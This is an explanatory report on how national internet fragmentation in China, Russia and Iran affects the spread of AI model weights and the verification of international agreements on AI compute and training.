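# How a fragmented internet would change the spread of AI models and the verification of AI agreements

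## What a fragmented internet is, and what an AI agreement would need to check

A fragmented internet, sometimes called the "splinternet", is one that law, filtering or disconnection has divided along national lines. Most of the debate about it concerns speech, trade and surveillance, but it also matters for artificial intelligence. AI models spread over networks, either as files that people download or as services they use remotely. Governments that want common rules on AI also need some way to find out what computers in other countries are doing. Much of that information would travel over the same networks, so barriers that stop a model may also stop the evidence needed to check an agreement.

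### How networks join across borders

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which belong to phone companies, cloud providers, universities and governments. A message from one country to another needs a physical path, which across an ocean is nearly always a fibre-optic cable on the seabed that comes ashore at a landing station. It also needs a route, which the networks work out without central control, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. The domain name system (DNS) translates the names people type, such as example.org, into the numeric addresses machines use.

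A state can intervene at each of these. It can order a cable operator to cut, filter or copy traffic. It can order domestic networks to withdraw their BGP announcements, which leaves the rest of the world with no route to them; Egypt's main providers did this almost simultaneously in January 2011. It can make the country's DNS servers give a wrong answer, or none, for a banned site. Scholars of internet governance call such places points of control. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) defines them as the mechanisms and junctures that let whoever holds them restrict or shape the flow of information. Some are legal rather than technical. Data localization is a legal duty to store or process data inside a country, or a limit on sending it abroad. It works partly because a government can seize a server on its own soil or arrest the person who runs it.

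### Four degrees of split

"Fragmentation" covers conditions that have little in common for someone trying to check an agreement, so it helps to separate four degrees.

- In a *legal split* the networks stay connected, but law limits what data or services may cross the border, as the European Union's data protection law does for personal data.
- At a *filtered border* most traffic crosses, but the state blocks or slows chosen sites and protocols, as China does. The equipment and rules that do this make up a national firewall.
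- At an *allowlisted border* only traffic that the state has approved in advance crosses. The "white lists" on Russian mobile networks, which leave phones with approved services only while restrictions last, come close to this.
- In a *disconnection* ordinary international traffic stops, as it did in Iran in January 2026.

These degrees describe what ordinary users get. A bank or a ministry may keep a working foreign link when households have none. The degrees also don't run neatly from mild to severe for a verifier. An engineer can sometimes get a message past a filter, but a company that obeys a localization law will not send its records abroad, however good the connection. A government can move from one degree to another in hours, so an agreement that works only at today's degree of openness is fragile.

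Ortiz Freuler argues that the word "fragmentation" makes any state intervention sound like damage and so favours whoever currently dominates the network. The United States criticised India's early data-localization proposals, then from 2020 urged other governments to shut Chinese companies out of their networks. Ortiz Freuler prefers "re-networking", since the total number of connections keeps growing even as some degrade or disappear. The political point is fair, but for a verifier the total matters much less than whether the path from a particular data centre to the people checking it still works.

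### Models, weights and compute

A trained AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers called *weights*. *Training* produces the weights from data, and *inference* is running the finished model to get answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Developers release models in two main ways. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A *hosted model* stays on its provider's servers and people use it over the network, so the provider can refuse a customer and a government can block the connection. A country that blocks foreign connections therefore cuts off models hosted abroad, but people there can keep using an open-weight model once one copy has been brought in.

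*Compute* means the processing capacity of AI chips. Companies can own or rent it, and rented chips may be in another country. The state where the chips are and the state whose company uses them may then each have only part of the information about how they are used.

### What an agreement might limit

Most proposals for international rules would limit one of three things. Some would cap the size of training runs, usually by the number of arithmetic operations a run may use. Others would cap the number of advanced chips a country holds. Still others would restrict certain uses, for example by requiring safety tests before millions of people can use a powerful model.

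Size limits sound abstract, but they translate into buildings and months. The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to pick out the models that carry extra duties. The total for a run is roughly

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time.

Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in a number format common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 10,000 chips perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month, and 1,000 chips take about ten months. A cap on the number of chips therefore slows large runs but doesn't prevent them, and limiting the size of runs does little unless someone tracks chips over time.

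The most systematic treatment of how to check such rules is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper. It covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, which leaves out small-scale work. One of its example rules would require tests of how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, with any unmanageable risk dealt with before wide release. The paper argues that verification is much the same whichever rule the parties choose, because a verifier has to establish which models, data and code the chips actually used, and can then run the relevant tests on them. It also concedes that a fully checkable rule can still miss its purpose, since showing that a training run stayed under some number of operations does not show that the resulting model is safe.

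The United States and China are a long way from agreeing on rules of this sort. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue is also meant to share methods of testing models, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi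 urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities can rent. Trump and Xi will meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As of the start of December 2026, the two countries have published no limits on training or chips and no method of checking anything they have agreed.

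### What a verifier must show

Any agreement that sets limits has a *prover*, which shows that it is complying, and a *verifier*, which checks. In a treaty between two states, each state plays both roles. Checking matters because a state that limits itself alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage, and Baker and colleagues think states may refuse to limit themselves at all if they cannot trust that others are doing the same.

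The verifier must show that declared work is what the prover says it is, and that no significant work has gone undeclared. Suppose a state declares one data centre with 20,000 chips. It reports that over the past three months the chips trained one model, answered customers' requests, and stood idle a tenth of the time. To check the declared work, the verifier asks whether that training run really produced that model, and whether the safety test results in the report belong to it. To check for undeclared work, the verifier asks whether the state is using chips in another building that it left out of the report, and whether the declared chips were really idle when the state says they were. On the arithmetic above, a tenth of 20,000 chips over three months could perform about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than half of a 10<sup>25</sup> run.

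Showing only one of these gives little assurance. Inspectors could audit a declared site flawlessly while a hidden site operates elsewhere, or search thoroughly for hidden sites without knowing what the declared ones are running.

A divided internet makes the two tasks hard in different ways. For declared work, the prover is cooperating, at least in form, and the evidence is in a known place, but it is difficult to get the evidence out of the country or to get inspectors and their equipment in. For undeclared work, the verifier has to search without the prover's help, often from outside the country. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches that could cover both tasks, including security features inside chips, devices attached to chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence. They expect the hardware methods to remain open to evasion until much more research is done,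 while the methods that rely on people are closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work.

A party can also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement could define refusal as a violation in its own right, and that inspectors could presume it hides something worse, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A fragmented internet makes refusal harder to recognise. For the first few days, a government that cuts its international links during a wave of protests looks much the same from outside as one that cuts them because inspectors are about to find something. Treating every lost connection as a breach will produce false accusations, while excusing every one will let violators avoid inspection by disconnecting. The drafters need to decide in advance how long a disconnection may last and what the disconnected party must do when it ends.

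### Control and monitoring

*Control* is a state's ability to stop something on its own territory, and *monitoring* is another state's ability to see it. Whether a closed internet would make AI easier or harder to govern depends on which of the two is meant, though people often treat them as one.

The United States was able to monitor Brazil's internet traffic through undersea cables even though it could not switch anything off in Brazil. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that the agency was intercepting traffic at cable landing points in the United States. As Ortiz Freuler recounts, Brazil sent most of its traffic for the EU through those points, because the only direct cable from South America to Europe was small. According to one NSA slide, even messages between Brazil and Iran would pass through the United States, where the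 agency could extract them. Brazil responded by speeding up work on EllaLink, a direct cable to Europe. Each of its four fibre pairs carries about 78 times as much as the old cable did. In this case, adding a connection reduced what an outsider could monitor.

Control without monitoring is just as possible. A government might forbid large training runs and strictly enforce the ban on its own companies, but keep its networks so closed that no outsider could confirm its compliance and its treaty partners would have to take its word for it.

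A divided internet could make the spread of AI models easier to control. If all foreign traffic passes through a few crossings that the state supervises, the state can keep its people away from a dangerous hosted model, block downloads of weights, and hold on to the weights its own companies produce. In March 2000 Bill Clinton, then US president, compared Chinese efforts to control the internet to "nailing Jello to a wall", and few people would say that now. But a file has to get through only once, and it can also travel on a drive in someone's luggage. The crossings are also useful only if the government that supervises them wants to stop the thing in question. Governments usually want to stop crime, but they may not want to stop violations of a treaty, where the party that the other side worries about is the government itself.

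The other expectation is that closed borders would stop outsiders from monitoring what happens inside. Foreign researchers cannot reach servers to probe them, remote checks on chips get no reply, whistleblowers have no safe way to send documents, and the government decides which public records foreigners see. This expectation also has limits. Satellites can photograph data centres regardless of network restrictions, and chip makers keep sales records. A state can also add a verifier's connection to the allowlist of traffic it lets through an otherwise closed border.

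Both expectations can be right about the same country at the same time. It would be a mistake for drafters to treat a state's control over its own networks as assurance to other parties, because the tighter that control is, the more those parties depend on the state's honesty. How much weight either expectation deserves depends on how tightly the state can close its network border, and on whether it would keep a verifier's connection open after closing everything else. There are years of evidence from China, Russia and Iran on how tightly states can close their networks, but neither Washington nor Beijing has yet published a plan for keeping a verifier's connection open.

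## How closed a national network can be: China, Russia and Iran

Countries often restrict some networks or users more than others. Phones in central Moscow lost mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March 2026, while home broadband there kept working. Iran cut almost everyone off from the foreign internet that spring but let approved users stay connected. To find out what still crosses a border, a verifier has to check each kind of network separately, determine in which direction traffic is disrupted, and ask who is exempt.

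### China: a filter with a slow road in

China's national firewall can interfere at several stages of a connection. When a computer looks up the IP address of a banned domain name, the firewall sends a false answer that arrives before the true one. It discards traffic to IP addresses on a blocklist. It also reads the first messages of a connection, which often carry the site's domain name unencrypted, and if the name is banned, it sends forged commands to close the connection. These methods work on foreign repositories of AI models as well as on newspapers.

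*Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (Ensafi, Winter and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to test connections between machines that the researchers did not control. They used it to see which Chinese addresses could reach Tor, an anonymity network that China blocks. Most of the filtering seemed to happen at internet exchange points, where networks meet to swap traffic. It failed occasionally in every part of the country, and one block of addresses appeared to reach parts of Tor freely. The results are twelve years old and the equipment has changed since, but they show that a national filter can have gaps and exemptions that its published rules don't mention.

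Traffic that the firewall lets through may still be very slow. Zhu, Man and colleagues (2020) measured transfer speeds between machines in 29 countries and regions, and mainland China stood out for its slow transfers. The slowdown affected 79% of the tested pairs with a receiver in China, and more than 70% fell below one megabit per second for over five hours a day. In *Characterizing transnational Internet performance in China* (2020), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, the team adds that data packets were lost only on the way into China. Computers send data more slowly when packets are lost because they treat the loss as a sign of congestion.

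In most of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the bottleneck appeared to lie deep inside China, which they took as a sign of poor infrastructure for foreign traffic rather than of the firewall. The points where they found the firewall operating coincided with the bottleneck in only about a third of cases. From outside, though, it is hard to tell an overloaded link from a policy of slowing foreign traffic.

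For a verifier, the direction of the slowdown matters more than its cause. At one megabit per second a terabyte takes about three months to arrive, so sending large files or software to a Chinese site over an ordinary connection could be impractical. Logs and other evidence leaving China would travel in the direction where the team saw no loss as of 2020.

People who pay can get across much faster. *Airports* are Chinese subscription services that carry customers' traffic past the firewall, and *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) measured their speeds for a week from three places in the country. Popular services had a median speed of 209 megabits per second, which would move that terabyte in under eleven hours. The median was 104 for other services and 46 for the cheapest group. About 15% of the measurements fell below one megabit per second, nearly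 all of them on a few bad services. The figures probably overstate the services' speeds, since the researchers tested only servers with short delays and only against one foreign company's network.

It is much harder to establish how many people use such services than how fast the services run, because sellers have every reason to hide their customer numbers and survey respondents would have to admit to breaking the rules. The speeds show that the firewall is a weak barrier to a determined customer with a little money, but not whether most people bother to get past it.

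### Firewalls for sale

Other governments can now buy much of this technology. In September 2025 a hacktivist group published more than 500 gigabytes of internal files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of the Great Firewall. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the files, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth government it could not identify.

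Governments use the Geedge equipment to filter content, watch users, carry out targeted shutdowns and block virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted tunnels that hide what a user is connecting to. In Myanmar, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, operators reportedly watch as many as 81 million simultaneous connections from the country's main exchange points. Pakistan runs the equipment alongside remnants of an older system, so a government doesn't need to start from scratch. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, describes software that lets security agencies look up VPN users and use the results to write new blocking rules. New features arrive as software updates, so a client government can tighten its controls without installing new hardware.

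Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge staff manage the foreign systems remotely from China, and that students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have had access to data on the clients' internet users. The company also runs trials in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu. If the traffic of a verifier for an AI agreement leaves a client country through this equipment, it would be prudent to assume that someone in China can see when the verifier connects, and might be able to interrupt the connection.

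### Russia: from blocklist to allowlist

Russia's network is hard to close. It has thousands of independent operators and dozens of exchange points, unlike the networks of Iran and Belarus, according to Russia.Post, a site that publishes analysis of Russian affairs. When Roskomnadzor, the state censorship agency, tried to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018, it blocked millions of addresses belonging to cloud companies such as Amazon, and then gave up.

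Under Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019, every provider has a state filtering box on its network that only Roskomnadzor controls, according to *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026), a guide by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona. The boxes recognise types of traffic as well as destinations, and can slow a service by any percentage the agency chooses. In the summer of 2024 the authorities slowed YouTube until it was close to unusable, though they never formally blocked it. Klimarev traced the slowdown in Google's public traffic figures in *Throttling YouTube in Russia*, a talk to network operators.

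A telecoms source told the newspaper Kommersant that the boxes can't always handle the load, so blocked sites sometimes come back. The government plans to raise their capacity two and a half times by 2030, to 954 terabits per second, which implies about 380 today. Some providers also let traffic pass around the boxes, and Mediazona found that magistrates in Moscow and St Petersburg had convicted providers for this.

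Russia has gone much further with mobile networks. ISDP (2026), a Stockholm research institute, describes a progression from disconnection tests in the North Caucasus to shutdowns in the Russian heartland. A volunteer project called Na Svyazi ("Stay in Touch") counted about 11,900 mobile shutdowns in 2025 (Goble, 2026, *Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025*). There were 68 in May and nearly 2,000 in August. Officials say the shutdowns stop Ukrainian drones from using the mobile network. But the Pacific regions of Primorye, Sakhalin and Kamchatka had them too, and the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, cites evidence that few of the early shutdowns coincided with real attacks.

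To soften the effect, the government introduced an allowlist in September 2025. It started with 57 sites, including the state services portal, banks, the search company Yandex and the large online shops. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) that by November 2026 the list held more than 900 services and was close to its technical limit. Users may be able to reach fewer sites in practice. In August, CNews' *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* (2026) put the number at a few dozen, varying by operator, and reported that more than 60% of mobile sessions in the first half of the year were restricted in some way. Mobile traffic fell by up to 40% in some regions over the same months, according to CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026).

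Allowlisting is difficult partly because unrelated sites often share an internet address. An operator that lets an approved shop through may also let through other services at the same address, including a VPN. In August 2026 the ministry therefore told hosting companies to move approved services into separate address ranges, a plan the security service, the FSB, had already endorsed, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). Once the services are moved, switching a network from filtering to allowlisting should be quicker and let less unapproved traffic through.

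The state can also put pressure on anyone on the list by threatening to remove them. Mediazona reports that some banks were removed after they failed to install the FSB's interception equipment. In March 2026 the ministry told internet companies that they might be removed unless they turned away customers using VPNs. If a verifier's connection were put on such a list, the security services would probably have a say in whether it stayed there.

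The mobile allowlist tells us little about data centres, though. *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), from the Polish state-funded research centre OSW, estimates that mobile networks carry 50 to 70% of Russia's data traffic, but large computing sites connect by cable. Businesses with broadband kept operating during the Moscow shutdown, so a data centre's foreign link could have worked even while mobile internet around it was down.

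### Iran: disconnection with exceptions

Iran has spent years building a national information network of domestic data centres, payment systems and online services that should keep running when foreign links stop. A state firm, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, runs the foreign gateways, so the government can cut off foreign internet traffic at a handful of places.

Iran cut internet access in June 2025, during the war with Israel. The Internet Society, a non-profit that tracks shutdowns, recorded restrictions from 13 June, a near-total cut from 18 June and full service on 25 June. The next shutdown came during mass protests. Cloudflare (2026), a US company that carries a sizeable part of the world's web traffic, saw traffic from Iran fall to almost nothing on 8 January 2026. Apart from two short returns, it stayed there until 27 January. The national network did not work as advertised,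 because many Iranian sites, including those of the main news agencies, also became unreachable, according to the Internet Society. International phone calls stopped in both directions for about 20 days.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the government cut the country's internet connection again. Traffic dropped to well under 1% of its earlier level and began to recover only on 26 May, after 88 days. The monitoring firm NetBlocks, quoted by Ynet, put the total at 2,093 hours and called it the longest national shutdown on record, excluding North Korea, which has hardly connected at all. Including the January shutdown, Iran was offline for roughly three-quarters of the days from 1 January to 26 May.

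Iran's shutdown never cut off everyone. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), by a project that monitors Iranian internet policy, describes two routes that bypass the national firewall. People with official approval hold "white" SIM cards, and approved customers can buy a service called Internet Pro. Foreign traffic began rising on 18 May, eight days before access generally returned, apparently in large part because more people had been given these routes. Both tiers remained after the shutdown. Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026) quotes a message that one user sent to the broadcaster Iran International when connections slowed badly again in August. The user wrote that only Internet Pro customers could get online, at ten times the price.

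A government that disconnects its population can still keep chosen lines open for months, so it can't plausibly claim that cutting a verifier's line was technically necessary. This is less certain in the first days of a shutdown, because the January cut took down services the state presumably wanted to keep.

Even determined users struggled during and after the long shutdown. *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026), by ACLED, a group that collects data on political violence, found in June that the VPNs many Iranians relied on no longer worked or had become too expensive. By September, officials were describing VPN use as widespread again. Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, complained in Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* that mass use of VPNs weakens the state's control over online security. He blamed filtering for their use but gave no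 number. Mediazona also describes people of every political leaning in Russia learning to use VPNs, but could not say how many.

### Measuring closure from outside

Organisations that track internet shutdowns combine several kinds of data. The *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the digital rights group Access Now, draws on technical monitors such as Kentik and IODA, volunteer testers such as OONI, and local groups. Each kind of data misses something, and the gaps grow as a country closes its network.

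Routing announcements are public, so anyone can see when a country's networks withdraw them, as Egypt's did in 2011. During both of Iran's 2026 shutdowns, traffic vanished while announcements for IPv4, the older and still common type of address, stayed nearly constant. Monitoring IPv4 routes alone would not have revealed the shutdowns. Announcements for the newer IPv6 type did collapse, several hours before the January shutdown. Cloudflare concluded that Iran had filtered or allowlisted traffic instead of withdrawing its routes.

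IODA also sends messages to addresses inside a country and counts the replies. Its count for Iran jumped around noon UTC on 26 May. But a reply shows only that a machine is reachable. Filterwatch reports that the number of connected devices rose steeply that week while traffic per device fell to the lowest level on record. Engineers also found long artificial delays on the connections, which would spoil any attempt to locate a machine by timing its replies.

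Traffic volumes come closer to what users experience, but the size of the recovery depends on the baseline. Cloudflare put Iran's peak on 26 May at 40% of its 2026 maximum. Kentik, a network analytics company, found that traffic rose steadily from 39% to about 60% of its level before 8 January within three days. Another measure, of network capacity, was 86%. Filterwatch suspects that Iran reopened its gateways partly so that automated monitors would register a recovery. The head of the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company said that restoring traffic after so long takes several days. The steady rise in Kentik's figures fits that explanation, but the poor service that ACLED found a week later fits Filterwatch's. Traffic data can't show which is right, because they don't show why a connection is slow.

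Reports from people inside a country are the best evidence of what a filter blocks, but they are also the first evidence to disappear. Volunteers who have lost their connection can't send test results, and those who still can are likely to have some exemption from the blocking. Some of the most detailed figures on Russia's allowlists come from Vigo, a firm that makes network-monitoring software, which can publish them only as long as the authorities tolerate it.

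Country rankings can also mislead. The comparison site Top10VPN counted 37,166 hours of deliberate internet disruption in Russia in 2025 and 170 in Iran, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the Russian total must add up many local shutdowns, whereas Iran's came from a single national one. Freedom House, a US organisation that rates internet freedom, gave Iran 9 points out of 100 in 2026, the same as China and Myanmar, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026). The score may be a fair judgement of users' rights, but a verifier could not use it to tell which of the three still has working foreign links.

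These instruments all measure phones, homes and web browsing, not data centres. A data centre with its own foreign cable may behave quite differently. Before relying on any remote check, the parties would need to measure the path from the site being checked over weeks and agree on what is normal for it.

### What closure costs

The estimated cost of a shutdown rises quickly. *Countering Misinformation* (2026), from ASL19, a group that works on internet access in Iran, put the direct damage at more than $2.5 billion after 66 days of shutdown in 2026. Independent Persian reported a NetBlocks figure of $3.287 billion for the 88-day shutdown. Both work out to about $37 or $38 million a day, which suggests a fixed daily loss multiplied by the number of days, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate. *The price of access*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, estimates the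 broader cost at hundreds of trillions of rials a month. At the exchange rate used for the NetBlocks figure, that is less than $600 million a month, around half of what NetBlocks' daily rate implies, though the estimate may describe the period of partial access.

In a national survey that Iran's government published in May, 47.5% of respondents reported harm to their business or income from the internet restrictions, and only 8.2% wanted to keep them as they were. According to IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*, the communications minister warned in January that online firms could survive a shutdown for about 20 days on average. The next shutdown lasted more than four times that long. Economic losses may shorten a shutdown or cause a political fight over it, and in May a government committee voted nine to two to reconnect. But Iran's leaders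 accepted losses on this scale for nearly three months of war and ceasefire.

Russia has lost less money so far because it has closed less of its network. The first five days of the March shutdown cost firms in Moscow about 3 to 5 billion rubles ($38–63 million), according to The Week's *Moscow dials up censorship with new 'whitelist' system*. Extending the allowlist to every network would cost more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Russian companies rely on foreign hosting, security certificates and software updates, and many could not function if the list left these out. The list would also need constant revision as companies changed addresses. Russia.Post expects that foreign trade would stop and that the accounting systems of hundreds of thousands of smaller firms would fail.

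The cost to China of closing its network further is harder to estimate because its economy has grown up around the filter. The government has gone further in one region, cutting Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after the riots of July 2009. China and Russia also have data-localization laws, and would count as legally split even without their filters.

| Country | Usual degree, late 2026 | Furthest it has gone | What still crossed then | Costs that limit further closure |
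|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Filtered border | Disconnection of one region, 2009–10 | Ordinary filtered traffic in the rest of the country | Damage to exporters, foreign companies and researchers who need links abroad |
| Russia | Filtered border on fixed lines; allowlisted border on mobile networks during restrictions | Mobile shutdown in parts of Moscow for nearly three weeks, 2026 | Fixed broadband | Dependence on foreign hosting, certificates and updates; lost trade; thousands of operators to control |
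| Iran | Filtered border, often very slow, with unrestricted access for approved users | National disconnection for 88 days, 2026 | Under 1% of normal traffic, including approved users | Direct losses of perhaps $37 million a day; failing online firms; public anger and disputes within the state |

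## Stopping model weights from crossing a closed border

Governments that filter news can tolerate leaks, because slowing down most readers is enough for their purpose. Model weights are harder to hold back, because a single copy can be duplicated perfectly and stays useful for months. An agreement that relies on keeping a model inside or outside a country therefore depends on stopping the first copy.

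### The arithmetic of the first copy

By June 2026 Chinese developers were pushing into models with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), as Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. At 8 bits per parameter, a file of that size holds 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or one terabyte. Dividing by the speed of a connection gives the time it needs to cross:

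8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s.

At 1 Mbit/s, a speed that many connections into China fell below in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the file takes about 93 days.

A terabyte file takes 93 days to download over a 1 Mbit/s connection, but a hundred people who each fetch a different hundredth at that speed can have all of it in 22 hours. One person who wants to avoid attention can spread the download over a month at about 3 Mbit/s, roughly what a video stream uses. A border operator looking for unusually large transfers would struggle to notice either. The filtering boxes on Russian networks can together handle about 380 terabits a second, and a terabyte file would occupy that capacity for a fiftieth of a second.

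Customs officers can search luggage for drives, but they can't tell whether an encrypted drive holds model weights or personal files. Chinese engineers have reportedly flown drives full of training data abroad to use on rented chips, and weights take up much less space.

To keep model weights from crossing, a closed border has to stop every attempt. If it stops 95% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. If it stops 99%, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is still 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because guards learn from each seizure and smugglers from each failure, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

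Once a copy of the weights is inside the border, it can spread over domestic networks. A 1 Gbit/s link carries a terabyte in a little over two hours, and file-sharing software such as BitTorrent makes each downloader pass pieces on to others. If every holder makes one new copy a day, one copy becomes more than a thousand in ten days.

Anyone who gets a copy of a model's weights still needs enough chips to run it. The weights of a running model have to fit in the chips' memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, which in practice means two servers of eight. Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A government that can't keep the weights out may still be able to limit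 who has enough chips to use them. According to a prediction in Caixin Global, AI will split in hardware while models keep crossing borders, since governments can count chips and stop them at a port, but nobody can recall released weights. Limiting chips wouldn't stop people from running smaller models that need only a single good computer.

### What blocking Hugging Face achieved

China has blocked a source of weights for longer than any other country. Hugging Face, a New York company, operates the main public library of AI models, and people in China have needed a VPN to open it since at least 12 September 2023. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, published that autumn in the newsletter ChinaTalk by an anonymous contributor called L-Squared, gives two likely reasons: the site gave access to models that did not comply with China's new rules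 on generative AI, and officials may have wanted to nudge developers towards Chinese platforms.

After the block, one engineer in Beijing spent weeks calling government offices to have the site restored, and wrote to the centre that handles cybersecurity emergencies that training models had become almost impossible. But companies and universities tended to have legal VPNs and could keep working. Novices and independent programmers lost access, and some were nervous about using a VPN after the authorities confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who had used one.

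Chinese repositories could already meet some of the demand. Alibaba had started ModelScope in November 2022, ten months before the block, and by the end of July 2023 it had over 1,000 models and claimed 45 million downloads. The repositories' selection was limited at first. A search for "Llama", Meta's family of models, found about 200 results on Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, and over 9,000 on Hugging Face. Baidu's platform required contributors to use Baidu's own software framework, and companies were reluctant to put their models on a competitor's site. HF-Mirror, a site that passes Hugging Face's files on to users in China, has since filled some of the gap.

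The authorities never seem to have pursued copies of foreign models already inside the country, so the episode is weak evidence of what a state determined to remove a particular file could do. It does show that blocking the biggest repository mostly changes where people get their files. Llama had reached Chinese laboratories before the block. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, reports that many of them built their first language models on it.

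China's rules on what companies may offer the public probably had more effect than the block on the files. Draft requirements from the same period would have barred providers of public AI services from building on any foundation model not filed with the internet regulator, which would have ruled out nearly everything on Hugging Face. A company that could lose its office and licence will usually obey such a rule even if it already has the weights.

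Many models also travel out of China. Chinese developers publish on Hugging Face, which the firewall blocks in China. In the year to August 2025, their models made up 17.1% of all downloads from the site, slightly more than the 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of new modified models on the site were based on a Chinese model. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that no single source can track where open weights end up, because anyone with suitable machines can run them privately. Hugging Face's download counts also miss copies taken from mirrors or shared on drives.

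### Distribution with hardly any network

Cuba shows that mass distribution needs little connectivity. Since about 2008, when almost no Cuban home had internet access, distributors in Havana have put together a weekly collection of about a terabyte of films, television series, music, software and magazines, known as *El Paquete Semanal*, "the weekly package". Couriers take it to the provinces on hard drives, local sellers copy it, and customers pay a dollar or two to fill a memory stick with whatever they want. Anyone who takes the whole package receives data at an average of 13 Mbit/s, which would deliver a trillion-parameter model in about a week, compared with three months at 1 Mbit/s.

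The Cuban authorities mostly tolerated the package, partly because its compilers kept politics out. It is therefore good evidence about how to distribute files, but not about how to evade a government that is trying to stop them. North Korea is a better guide to evasion. Its government severely punishes people for having foreign films, yet the films still arrive on memory sticks and cards, though nobody outside can measure how many people see them. A weights file might fare worse than a film under such pressure, because only a few organisations could run a large model and the police would know where to look. But smuggling it in would take far fewer couriers.

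### Weights that their owners keep private

A closed border is therefore unlikely to keep out weights that a developer has published. Closely held weights are easier to contain because they exist in a handful of places, few people can reach them, and the owner wants to help keep them in. The question is whether a closed border adds anything to the owner's own security.

Meta's LLaMA is the best-known failure to contain model weights. In February 2023 the company announced a set of models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to them on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests but could not remove all the copies, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In July Meta released the next generation openly.

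Meta had given the weights to many people based on an application form, and one of them passed the file on, so the leak was not a failure of border controls. A US national firewall would have had to spot the file among everything else leaving the country, and it would not have stopped downloads between Americans.

An outgoing file is much easier to catch at the data centre than at a national border. Suppose a site answers a million questions a day and sends back 4 kilobytes of text each time. That is 4 gigabytes a day, so a stolen terabyte equals 250 days of ordinary output. The operator can cap outgoing traffic a little above the normal level, and a thief would then need months or would have to find another way out. At the border, the same terabyte is hard to pick out from the rest of the country's traffic. The data centre's advantage is smaller when a site also sends out video or large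 datasets, which raise the normal level.

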